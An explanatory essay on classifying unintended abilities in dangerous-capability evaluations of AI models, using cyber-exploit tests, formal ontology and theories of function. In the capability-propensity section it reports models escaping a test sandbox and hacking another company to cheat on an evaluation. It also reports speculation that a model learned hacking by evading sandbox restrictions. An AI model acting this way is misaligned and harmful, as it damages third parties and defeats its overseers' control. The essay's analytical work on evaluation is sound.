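# Classifying unintended but measurable abilities in dangerous-capability evaluation of AI models

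## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and when is an ability unintended?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies evaluate their own models before releasing them, and some outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also run these tests. The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

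Testers find some abilities that developers intended to produce and others that nobody intended, and it is not obvious how to classify the unintended ones. In everyday usage, a capability is anything a model can do. Formal ontology, the discipline that sorts things into kinds, uses "capability" more narrowly and separates it from "function", which is what a thing is for. "Ability" is a safer word for anything that a tester can measure a model doing.

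### How a language model gets its abilities

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights in two broad stages.

In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training nudges the weights so as to lower

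L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave high probability to the words that in fact came next. A quantity like L, which training adjusts the model to improve, is a training objective. It contains no term for programming, chemistry or French. But the text contains programs, chemistry papers and French novels, and a model predicts the next line of a program better if its weights capture something of how programs work. Skills of this sort build up because they lower L, and nobody has to ask for them individually.

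Post-training then adjusts the model towards behaviour that its developers want. They may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score can come from a person or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers choose the targets in post-training, but each adjustment changes weights that the model also uses for many other things, and practice on one kind of task can improve performance on another.

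Companies publish few details about how they train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes pre-training on public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. It also mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to produce an assistant with certain values. An outsider cannot tell from this which skills the model practised.

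*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the field much of its present vocabulary. It warned that this way of building models could produce skills in deception, cyberattack or weapons design that the developer never sought. Since the developer's plans are then no guide to what the model can do, someone has to test it.

### From threat to decision

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might do what harm and what stands in their way. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, emphasizes this scenario in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). On this account, an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle for a particular actor. For example, advice on laboratory technique may be of little use to a novice with no laboratory but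 quite useful to a trained team that has one.

The evaluators derive an ability to test from the scenario. Suppose the threat is an attacker who knows of a flaw in a web browser but cannot make use of it. The ability to test is then exploit development, turning a known flaw into code that makes the program do something it should not allow. The evaluators then need test items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes one such test, which grew out of work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The model gets 50 categories of crash from an old version of Firefox, whose flaws Mozilla has since repaired, and must use them to copy a secret to another directory. It has five tries per category, 250 in all. A full exploit earns 1, partial control 0.5, and no progress 0.

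This choice of items and success conditions operationalises the ability, but it is always a stand-in. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox (a barrier that confines damage) and other layers of defence, so a full score does not amount to a working attack on somebody's computer. The gap between the test and the real task can be even larger in biology. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of the models on completing the multistage work itself.

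The evaluators then try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They supply tools and time, and usually switch off the safeguards that would block dangerous requests. Small changes to the setup can affect the score. On ExploitBench, a test with 16 graded steps towards a complete exploit, Opus 5 averaged 9.62 steps without intervention and 10.14 when the testing software prompted it to continue after it had stopped early.

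The evaluation produces a score. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 tries, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 221 for the stronger Mythos 5. The last steps are to compare the result with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer has promised safeguards, and to decide what to do.

Comparing a model's scores with a capability threshold requires someone to judge what the scores imply about what people could do in the world. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches "CB-2" if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise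 need to develop a new kind. Neither definition contains a number. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it treats Opus 5 as having passed partly because it already treated weaker models that way.

For Shevlane and colleagues, the decision could be anything from delaying a training run to limiting deployment. The company released Opus 5 to the public and added classifiers, separate programs that screen requests. The classifiers let the model look for flaws in source code but block it from writing exploits.

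### Capability, propensity and affordance

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do (its propensity) and proposed different tests for each. A third factor is the model's affordances, which are features of its deployment, such as tools or a network connection, that let its abilities have effects.

One of AISI's tests shows the difference between capability, propensity and affordance. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. This is evidence of capability but not of propensity, because the testers had told the model to attack. Testing whether it would do so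 unasked needs a different experiment. The model's access to the network was an affordance that AISI supplied, and removing it would stop the model from reaching the network without changing its ability. AISI adds that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Safeguards can make a product score differently from its underlying model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, and Mythos 5 scores far better. Both scores are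 correct, but a report that gives one of them has to specify whether it concerns the model or the product.

Testers also do not always control a model's affordances. Musheno recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The models used their abilities to obtain access that OpenAI had not meant to provide. An assessment that assumes a model will have only its present affordances can therefore understate what a sufficiently able model will be able to use.

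### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's technical account.

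The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in Firefox, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a second test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control over what the program does next, on ten targets.

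Mythos Preview was already close to the top score on the standard tests, with a perfect score on one public set of hacking challenges, so Carlini and colleagues turned to flaws that nobody had yet reported. This also ruled out the possibility that the model was simply remembering a flaw it had read about during pre-training. Mythos Preview found unreported flaws in every major operating system and web browser, the oldest of them 27 years old. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time of the announcement, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details, and outsiders could check only a small part of the work.

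Independent evidence supports much of this, but more strongly for exploiting flaws than for finding them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about its lead in finding flaws. Many more flaws were found after April, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability.

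Epoch AI also clarified that some outside testers had used an early snapshot of the model, weaker than the one partners received in April. The April version later completed an industrial-control simulation that the model had failed to complete in AISI's first report. Later models have overtaken both versions. Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5.1 as at least equal to Mythos 5 on its cyber tests.

After seeing the results, Anthropic judged general release of the model too risky and gave selected organisations access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It states in a footnote that the decision to hold the model back does not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The decision did not follow the usual process, in which a score crosses a threshold and triggers safeguards.

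The case is useful here because Carlini and colleagues say where the ability came from. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

Not everyone accepts this. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on cyberattacks, though its author has no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative. A computer can easily check whether an attack has worked, which makes attacks convenient training tasks. The gains were also much larger in cybersecurity than elsewhere, and in the author's experience a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted training. A forum post, *Is Mythos good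 at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes*, suggests instead that training accidentally rewarded the skill when the model got around restrictions to finish other tasks.

A spike in exploit success is some evidence of special training, but it is weaker than it looks, because moderate general progress can also produce one. An exploit needs many steps to go right in succession. If it takes ten independent steps, and general progress raises the chance of success at each from 70 to 95 per cent, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 3 per cent to about 60.

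Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the company "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The model still improved a great deal on them. In a version of the open-source software test, it made some progress on 79.4 per cent of targets, almost level with Mythos 5 at 80 per cent. AISI found that an early snapshot performed similarly to the two Mythos models on its network simulations. General training can therefore greatly improve a model's cyber abilities, which gives some support to the account of Carlini and colleagues. But Opus 5 achieved full control on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Either targeted training of the Mythos models or a difference in general ability could explain that gap. These inferences all depend on the company's own description of its training.

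### When an ability is unintended

As a working definition, an unintended ability is one that the developers did not aim to produce, whether or not they foresaw it. If Anthropic's account is right, exploit development in Mythos Preview qualifies. It also qualifies in Opus 5, although by July the company had good reason to expect it and had tests ready. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training Opus 4.7, which was released soon after Mythos Preview. Any ability that remained after such an effort was one the developers did not want but knew might remain.

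The definition depends on what the developer aimed for, not on what caused the ability. If the forum post is right that training rewarded Mythos Preview for breaking restrictions, the skill would be a product of reward but still unintended, because nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to earn reward that way. What a model can do, how it gained that ability and whether anyone wanted it to are therefore separate questions.

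Whether an ability counts as intended also depends on how it is described. Anthropic certainly wanted a model that understands how programs fail, since a programmer needs that understanding to repair them, but by the company's account it did not intend the ability to write exploits. An evaluator who calls an ability unintended should therefore describe it as narrowly as the test does. Whether intending one skill makes a closely related dangerous skill "designed" depends on what one means by design.

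Two models could each write 181 working exploits on the Firefox test even if one company spent months training its model on exactly such tasks and the other never considered them. Both models could give an attacker the same help. The test results wouldn't show which model was trained to write exploits, or whether writing exploits is a capability of both in the stricter sense, a function of one of them, or something that neither term describes.

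## Is an unintended ability a disposition, a capability or a function?

Formal ontologists define all three words exactly. The most widely used definitions come from Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a short list of very general categories, such as object, quality and process. People in different fields share these categories so that they can combine their data. BFO's developers made it for biology and medicine. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) report in *Capabilities* that some 600 open-source projects now use it, that it is an international standard, and that the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies adopted it as a baseline in 2024.

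### How the three classes nest

Some features of a thing, such as its mass, are fully present whenever they exist, while others show only when something happens. A glass on a shelf is always fragile, but its fragility shows only when it breaks. In BFO, the breaking is the "realization" of the fragility. A feature of this second kind is a disposition if it depends on how the thing is built, and a role if it depends on the thing's surroundings. Being tenured is a role because an assistant professor gains tenure when somebody signs a document, without any change in her body.

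BFO has long included disposition and function. Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, in an earlier paper also called *Capabilities*, proposed a class between them, and Beverley and colleagues refined it. The definitions come to this:

- x is a disposition of a material thing if x cannot disappear without a physical change in the thing, and if the thing's physical make-up brings about the realization of x when, and because, the thing is in certain physical circumstances.
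- x is a capability if x is a disposition and some organism, or some group of organisms, has or once had an interest in its realization.
- x is a function if x is a disposition that rests on its bearer's physical make-up, and the bearer has that make-up because it came into being in order to realize processes of a certain kind. Evolution brings this about in living things, and intentional design in artefacts.

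An organism has an interest in its organs working, and a designer has an interest in a product doing what it was designed to do. Every function is therefore a capability, and every capability is by definition a disposition. But some dispositions are not capabilities, and some capabilities are not functions.

Merrell and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a water pump. Its function is to pump water, because it was made to meet somebody's need for that. The pump may also run without lubricant and withstand bad weather. These are capabilities because the owner benefits from them, but they are not why the pump exists. The pump probably hums as well, and if nobody cares about the hum, humming is a mere disposition. It could become a capability without any change to the pump itself. *Mental Capabilities*, by Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose engine noise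 becomes a capability once somebody uses it to scare away raccoons.

A disposition can be a capability even if the interested person does not know about it. Merrell and colleagues count the lubricant WD-40's ability to silence a squeaking hinge as a capability, whether or not the door's owner has heard of WD-40. They think people discover capabilities that already exist, which fits the way evaluators talk about test results.

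Anthropic says it never trained Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits. If that is right, exploit writing is a disposition and a capability of the model, but not a function. It is a disposition because a computer running the model will turn many known flaws into working exploits under suitable conditions, and would lose this ability only if something in the computer changed. It is a capability because attackers want exploits, as do defenders who need to prove that a flaw is serious. It is not a function because Anthropic did not build the model to write exploits. If another company built a model for that purpose, exploit writing would seem to be a function of that model, even if the two models had identical scores.

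Merrell and colleagues accept the same result for medicines. When researchers found that remdesivir, an antiviral drug developed for other diseases, could treat COVID-19, all existing batches acquired the capability to treat it. Only batches the manufacturer later made for that purpose had the function of treating it. Two chemically identical doses can therefore differ in function, and laboratory analysis could not show which one has the function.

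One can hold that writing code is a function of Mythos Preview and that writing exploits is only a capability, even though Anthropic built the model to write code and an exploit is code. A general function does not make every specific case of it a further function. Merrell and colleagues give the example of the digestive system, which has the function of digesting food and also has the capability to digest tiramisu. They regard the specific capability as a case of the general one, but they do not suggest that the digestive system exists to digest tiramisu.

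The deliberately trained model is the harder case. *Mental Capabilities* uses the example of learning the piano, which changes networks of neurons in the brain so that they make playing possible. Merrell and colleagues argue that these networks have capabilities but no functions, because pianos are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them, and the pianist does not design the networks, which change as a by-product of practice. A developer who trains a model to write exploits does not design the resulting weights either. If the argument carries over, even this intended ability is not a function of the weights. One possible answer is that a model, unlike a pianist, is a product made for a purpose, so the model as a whole can have functions although nobody designed its inner structure. That depends on whether training is enough like design, which a later section discusses. On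 either answer, the *unintended* ability is not a function in BFO's sense.

### Whose interest counts

For Beverley and colleagues, whether a disposition is a capability depends on what somebody wants, and an attacker's interest counts as much as anyone else's. An older definition, by Peter Koch, also required the disposition to be good for its bearer or the bearer's wider community, so a skill that helps only criminals might not be a capability. Beverley and colleagues dropped that requirement. They describe a man who has no conscience and is willing to kill. Most people would not call this a capability, but it certainly is one for a drug cartel's private army. They also accept that a person's brain tumour has capabilities if the person has enemies who want them dead.

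Interests are easy to have under the rules that Merrell and colleagues propose. A person with a plan has an interest in every process that the plan prescribes, and in anything that makes those processes possible or helps them go better. An attacker whose plan requires a browser exploit therefore has an interest in a model's writing one. Beverley and colleagues add that the interest must concern particular things that the person could bring about. An attacker who has no conceivable way of reaching a model may therefore have no interest in what it does. But this limit will seldom matter, because evaluators usually test models that a company hopes to release or whose weights somebody might steal. Once a disposition has become a capability, it remains one for as long as it exists, even if everybody loses interest in it.

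Merrell and colleagues raise the objection that nearly everything becomes a capability, and they accept that the class is extremely large. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose vocabulary, but it means that the interest criterion excludes almost nothing in tests for misuse. The threat scenario behind such a test already includes somebody who wants to do harm, and if such people exist, the interest exists too.

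The criterion makes a difference for dangers that nobody wants. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems are an example. The skill of breaking into computers is a capability, since attackers have an interest in it. But a *tendency* to do so unasked, in the middle of an evaluation, may serve nobody's goals. The model's own goals, if it has any, do not count, because both definitions restrict interests to organisms. (Merrell and colleagues allow for a charitable reading of "organism" that would include the inhabitants of distant planets, but they do not extend it to software.) The tendency would then be a mere disposition, and an evaluator who used the ontologists' definition to decide what to report could leave it out, even though it would be just as dangerous.

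A third version of the definition, published by the Industrial Ontologies Foundry for manufacturers, would exclude more. As of 2026, its *capability* entry defines a capability as a disposition "in whose realization some agent has an interest". The entry covers what it calls proper capabilities. According to a note, it is not meant to cover "task-based" capabilities, such as a stone's capability to kill when a person uses it. An attacker who uses a coding assistant to write an exploit also seems to be using it for a task it was not made for, so the note might exclude the abilities that evaluators look for.

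The exclusion may not be stable, though. To show that some capabilities are not functions, the same entry gives the example of a decaying stick on the forest floor, which has no function as a tool but which a chimpanzee may have an interest in using to get food out of a termite mound. Yet the chimpanzee uses the stick for a task just as the killer uses the stone. The Foundry classifies "capability" as a primitive term, without necessary and sufficient conditions, and plans to develop it further, so perhaps one should not read the wording too strictly. Mythos Preview also differs from the stone because it found and exploited flaws with little human help, while a stone contributes only weight and hardness. Even if a strict reading did exclude exploit writing from capabilities, exploit writing would still be a disposition, and the exclusion would reflect what is useful in a factory's records,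 not how much harm a thing can do.

### The broken pump

If every function is a capability, nothing can have a function that it is unable to perform. A pump with a snapped shaft seems to be a counterexample. It cannot pump, but pumping is still what it is for, which is why its owner calls it broken. Johannes Röhl and Ludger Jansen made this objection to BFO in 2014, using the example of a lung so damaged by cancer that it can no longer supply oxygen.

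Defenders of BFO reply partly by distinguishing degrees of damage. In *Function, role and disposition in Basic Formal Ontology*, Arp and Smith (2011) say that an attic fan with a missing screw keeps its function, although it cannot work until the screw is replaced, while a fan crushed beyond repair loses it. The pump with the snapped shaft would then keep its function as long as it could be repaired. To preserve the nesting, in which every function is a capability, the pump must also keep the corresponding capability. This sense of "capability" is broader than the one an evaluator has in mind, since it includes things the pump could do only after a repair.

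*Functions in Basic Formal Ontology* (Spear, Ceusters and Smith 2016) gives two answers for a lung damaged beyond repair. One is that the lung has lost its function but is still *supposed* to have it, because it is still a lung. The other is that it is no longer a lung. The philosopher Marc Artiga objected that to give the first answer is to concede the point, because what the lung is supposed to do then depends on its history and not on any disposition it has. Spear and colleagues respond that it depends on both the lung's history and its remaining structure, since a mere mass of cells is not supposed to do anything. Their answers keep the scheme consistent, but they base the judgement that a broken thing is for something on its kind and not on the individual thing. This is a drawback, because one reason for having a concept of function was to explain malfunction.

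The dispute has little effect on unintended abilities, because a model that nobody built to write exploits is not malfunctioning if it cannot write them. The difficulty arises when a company has trained a model to write exploits but it still cannot do so. People may disagree about whether such a model has the function of writing exploits, but an attacker could not use it to write them.

### Where the ability is, if a model is information

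BFO assigns dispositions only to material things, or at least defines them in terms of a physical make-up. A model's weights, however, are information that anyone with access can copy to another machine. BFO classifies such a copyable pattern as a "generically dependent continuant", like a novel, which survives as long as a copy exists. On a strict reading of BFO, these patterns have no dispositions, and therefore no capabilities or functions, so Mythos Preview has none either.

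Beverley and colleagues reply that saying software can do something is shorthand for saying that the hardware has the capability while it runs the software. This is a fairly natural solution, since model weights stored on a disk don't carry out attacks unless hardware runs them.

Neuhaus (2025), in *Dispositions and Roles of Generically Dependent Entities*, finds the reply inadequate. He points out that engineers speak of the function of software in the same way as they speak of the function of a bridge, and that the brakes of a car depend on a program as well as on pads and drums. Barry Smith, one of BFO's main developers, suggested to him that a statement about a pattern is really about the things that carry it. Neuhaus works the suggestion out as a definition. For a pattern m and a type of disposition D,

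m counts as having D ↔ for every y, if y carries m, then y has a disposition of type D

His main objection to this is that the carriers can be physically very different. The story of Hansel and Gretel scares children whether it is in ink, in braille or on stone tablets, so it is implausible that the physical make-up of the copies explains the scare. The same goes for model weights that give much the same answers on two different makes of chip.

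The word "every" causes a further problem for AI models. A backup tape also carries the weights but cannot write exploits, so the definition implies that Mythos Preview lost the ability as soon as Anthropic made a backup. One could restrict the definition to machines running the model, which is what Beverley and colleagues intended.

Neuhaus would rather change BFO so that a pattern can have its own dispositions, which cannot disappear unless its parts or their arrangement change. For material things, he keeps the condition about physical qualities. The ability to write exploits would then be a disposition of the weights and last until somebody altered them. This fits well with the distinction between abilities and affordances, because changing a model's affordances does not change its weights.

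Both accounts can classify exploit writing as a capability, but they disagree about what has it. If a thief copies the weights, then on Neuhaus's account the thief already has something that can write exploits. On the account of Beverley and colleagues, the thief has such a thing only after finding enough hardware to run the model. Someone assessing the threat needs to know that the thief has the weights and that the thief needs hardware to run the model, and can describe both facts in either vocabulary.

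### What other theories of function imply

BFO's definition of function is only one of several, and the others disagree about unintended abilities. Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973) set the terms for much of the later debate. His formula, which Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, admires for its brevity, comes to this:

The function of X is Z if and only if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there.

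A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both happen because the heart is there, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is a function. The formula also covers artefacts, since a sundial's pointer is there because it casts a shadow that shows the time.

For a model, X in Wright's formula is whatever structure in the weights enables it to write exploits. If that structure is there because it helped the model write and repair ordinary code, then writing exploits is not its function. But if the rival account is right, and training accidentally rewarded Mythos Preview for getting around restrictions, then the structure is there partly because it defeats restrictions. Defeating restrictions is then one of its functions, although nobody wanted it, because Wright's formula depends on what caused the structure to be there, and that cause need not be an intention.

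Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that the formula counts too many things as functions. In his example, gas leaks from a crack in a laboratory hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The crack is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the crack, but nobody would say that releasing gas is the crack's function. An ability would satisfy the formula in the same way if it survived because it helped a model cheat on the tests meant to detect it.

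Selected-effect theories avoid this by requiring a history of copying or selection. Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), identified a trait's function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Ruth Millikan has a similar theory of "proper functions", in which, roughly, an item has a proper function if it descends from earlier items that did something that helps explain why items of this kind exist now. The crack in the hose has no ancestors, so it has no function. Neander thought her account captured what biologists mean by "function". Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) instead offers hers as a theoretical definition, and argues that theories without history cannot deal properly with things that are unable to perform their functions. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because of what its ancestors did.

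BFO's account broadly follows Millikan's, as Beverley and colleagues note, but it also requires the thing to still have the relevant disposition. This requirement causes the problem with the broken pump.

On a selected-effect theory, an ability that arose purely as a side effect of general training is not a function. If training accidentally rewarded the ability, whether it is a function depends on whether training counts as the kind of selection process the theory requires. If a company aimed at the ability, its intentions may be enough to make the ability a function, just as a designer's intentions give a tool its function.

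Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption behind all of these theories, that to give a thing's function is to explain why it is there. Scientists, he argued, cite functions to explain how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can produce cars because each worker or machine on it can do a simpler task, and because the tasks fit together in a certain order. His definition, slightly simplified, is as follows:

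The function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of how s is able to ψ, if and only if (a) x can φ in s, and (b) A appropriately and adequately explains how s is able to ψ, in part by citing x's ability to φ.

Cummins leaves history out of his definition and explicitly sets aside the intentions of designers and users. So whether writing exploits is a model's function depends on the system the model is part of. Suppose that in a criminal group that breaks into companies, one member picks the targets, a model writes the exploits and another member sells the data. Writing exploits is then the model's function relative to an analysis of how the group makes its money, whether or not the developer intended it. The model would have a similar function in a security team that used it to prove that flaws are serious.

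Cummins adds that an analysis is worthwhile only if it cites abilities that are simpler than the ability it explains, or of a different type. If the model carries out nearly the whole attack on its own, we explain almost nothing by saying that the group can break in because its model can. On this theory, a model that attacks without any larger system around it has no function, although its parts may have functions. Cummins's concept therefore applies less as a model becomes more dangerous by itself.

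Critics object that causal-role theories count too many effects as functions. Spear and colleagues point out that a heart in fibrillation also contributes causally to the state of the body, though quivering is surely not its function. Cummins also requires that a thing be able to perform its function, so a pump with a snapped shaft does not have the function of pumping.

In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory specifically for artefacts. They start from plans of use, which are series of actions, some involving the artefact, that somebody carries out to reach a goal. A person can ascribe an ability to an artefact as its function, relative to a plan, if the person believes with good reason that the artefact has the ability and that the ability helps the plan succeed. The plan's developer must also have chosen the artefact for that ability and passed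 the plan on to others.

On this theory, exploit writing was not a function of Mythos Preview relative to a plan for using it as an ordinary coding assistant. But people can devise new plans for an artefact after it is made. If a partner in Project Glasswing works out a procedure in which the model writes an exploit to show that a flaw is real, and teaches it to colleagues, then exploit writing is a function relative to that plan. The same would be true if a criminal published a guide to writing exploits with the model. A lone attacker who improvises and tells nobody does not meet the last condition.

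BFO treats such repurposing differently. Spear and colleagues say that sticks picked up in the woods and used as chopsticks acquire a role, because that use doesn't explain why the sticks exist. Defensive work would thus be a role of Mythos Preview, but could be a function of a later model that Anthropic built for that work.

The table gives each theory's verdict on whether exploit writing is a function, for three possible histories of the ability.

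| Theory | Side effect of general training | Training rewarded it by accident | Developer trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFO | No | No | Yes, if training counts as design |
| Wright's formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selected effect | No | Only if training counts as selection | Yes, through the developer's aim |
| Causal role | Relative to a larger system that relies on it | Same | Same |
| Plan of use | Relative to a shared plan that relies on it | Same | Same |

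These theories may not compete. Godfrey-Smith resists merging the historical and causal-role concepts of function, and holds that unity is not always good. Either way, an evaluator who writes that hacking is "not a function" of a model would have to specify the theory, because under two of the five theories the answer depends on who is using the model and how.

### The accidental duplicate

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks up into its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell him from Davidson. Davidson thought that Swampman still could not recognise his friends, because he has never met them, and would mean nothing by the sounds he makes. Millikan's *On Swampkinds*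 opens with Davidson's passage.

Philosophers mostly discuss the Swampman case as a problem for theories on which thoughts get their content from a history of evolution and learning. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which its author's colleagues gave the case as their main reason for not accepting such a theory. The version for AI models is simpler because it does not require deciding whether the duplicate thinks.

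Suppose that a faulty machine fills a disk with random numbers, and that these happen to be exactly the weights of Mythos Preview. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion, so it will not happen. The improbability doesn't matter, because the case is only meant to separate what a model can do from how it came to exist. The argument then runs as follows:

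1. Two models with identical weights behave in the same way when they run on the same hardware with the same inputs and settings (and, where they choose words at random, with the same probabilities).
2. What an attacker can do with a model depends on how it behaves, not on where its weights came from.
3. The duplicate is therefore as dangerous as the original in the same circumstances.
4. Nobody designed the duplicate, and no process selected it for anything. On BFO's definition, Wright's formula and selected-effect theories, it has no functions at all.
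5. So a model can be as dangerous as any other without having a function of the historical kind.

The argument applies equally to a model that a company trained specifically to write exploits. A duplicate of that model that arose by chance would lack the function but write exploits just as well, so a historical function is not necessary for a hazard. Nor is it sufficient, because a model that was trained to write exploits but is hopeless at it may have the function on a selected-effect theory, yet it presents little danger.

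Defenders of historical theories can accept all this, as Spear and colleagues do in a more ordinary case. Röhl and Jansen had pointed out that chopsticks in a restaurant and two physically similar sticks in the woods have the same dispositions, although only the chopsticks have the function of an eating utensil. Spear and colleagues agree but see no problem, because they never claimed that things with the same dispositions must have the same functions. Such differences in function are to be expected if function depends partly on history.

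Another reply is that a duplicate would soon acquire functions. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) argues that Swampman's inner states come to have content once there is a suitable causal reason for their *continued* presence. Similarly, if a company found the random disk and kept it because the model on it wrote good exploits, exploit writing might become a function. But the model would have been dangerous as soon as somebody could run it, and acquiring a function later would not make it more dangerous.

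BFO's concept of capability fits this case much better. Once the duplicate runs on a computer, it has the same disposition as the original, and attackers who can reach it have the same interest in it. Its level of risk may differ, however, because a duplicate on a disk that nobody ever finds harms nobody. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) argues that risk is a role and not a disposition, which means that it depends on circumstances outside the thing. In its example, an unstable ceiling endangers a man named Paul. If Paul leaves the room, the ceiling keeps its instability, which is a disposition, but the risk to him is gone.

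Evaluators therefore should not ask for a historical function when they classify hazards, and a developer cannot make an ability less serious by showing that it lacks one. This argument does not apply to Cummins's theory, since the duplicate would have the same causal-role functions as the original in the same system. But those functions vary with the system, so they are a poor label for a model that many different people will use.

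A model's history still matters for other questions. The argument is about models with identical weights, but real models with equal scores on a test have different weights and may differ on anything the test left out. If an evaluator knows that one model was trained on browser exploits for months and the other became good at them through general programming, they have some idea of where else to look. History also matters to anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for what it set out to build. A developer who wants the next model to lack the ability needs to know what produced it in this one.

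## How does biology classify traits that were never selected for?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help organisms survive and reproduce. It has no intentions, so biologists can ask what a trait does now and how it came to be there, but not whether anybody wanted it. They have argued for decades about how much a trait's present use reveals about its origin.

### Adaptation, by-product and exaptation

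The West Indian land snail *Cerion* almost always has a white, thick and rather squat shell on windy, rocky coasts. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, treat this shell as an ordinary adaptation, a trait that selection favoured because of what it does for the animal.

Other features of a shell are by-products. A snail that grows by coiling a tube around an axis inevitably leaves a hollow along that axis, called the umbilicus. Selection may have favoured the coiling, but the hollow comes with it whether or not it is useful. Gould and Lewontin explain the idea with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Putting a dome on such arches always produces spandrels. Under the dome, artists decorated the four spaces already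 there with mosaics, which fit so well that one could suppose the architect had planned the arches around them. Biologists have since used "spandrel" to mean a by-product.

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, coined the term "exaptation" for a trait that now helps its bearer but that selection did not build for its present role. Selection may have built it for another role or not built it at all. For example, a few species of snail protect their eggs in the umbilicus, though the vast majority do not, according to a Monthly Review account of Gould's later work. In those few species, the umbilicus is an exaptation. Gould and Vrba also proposed calling what an adaptation does its "function" and what an exaptation does only its "effect".

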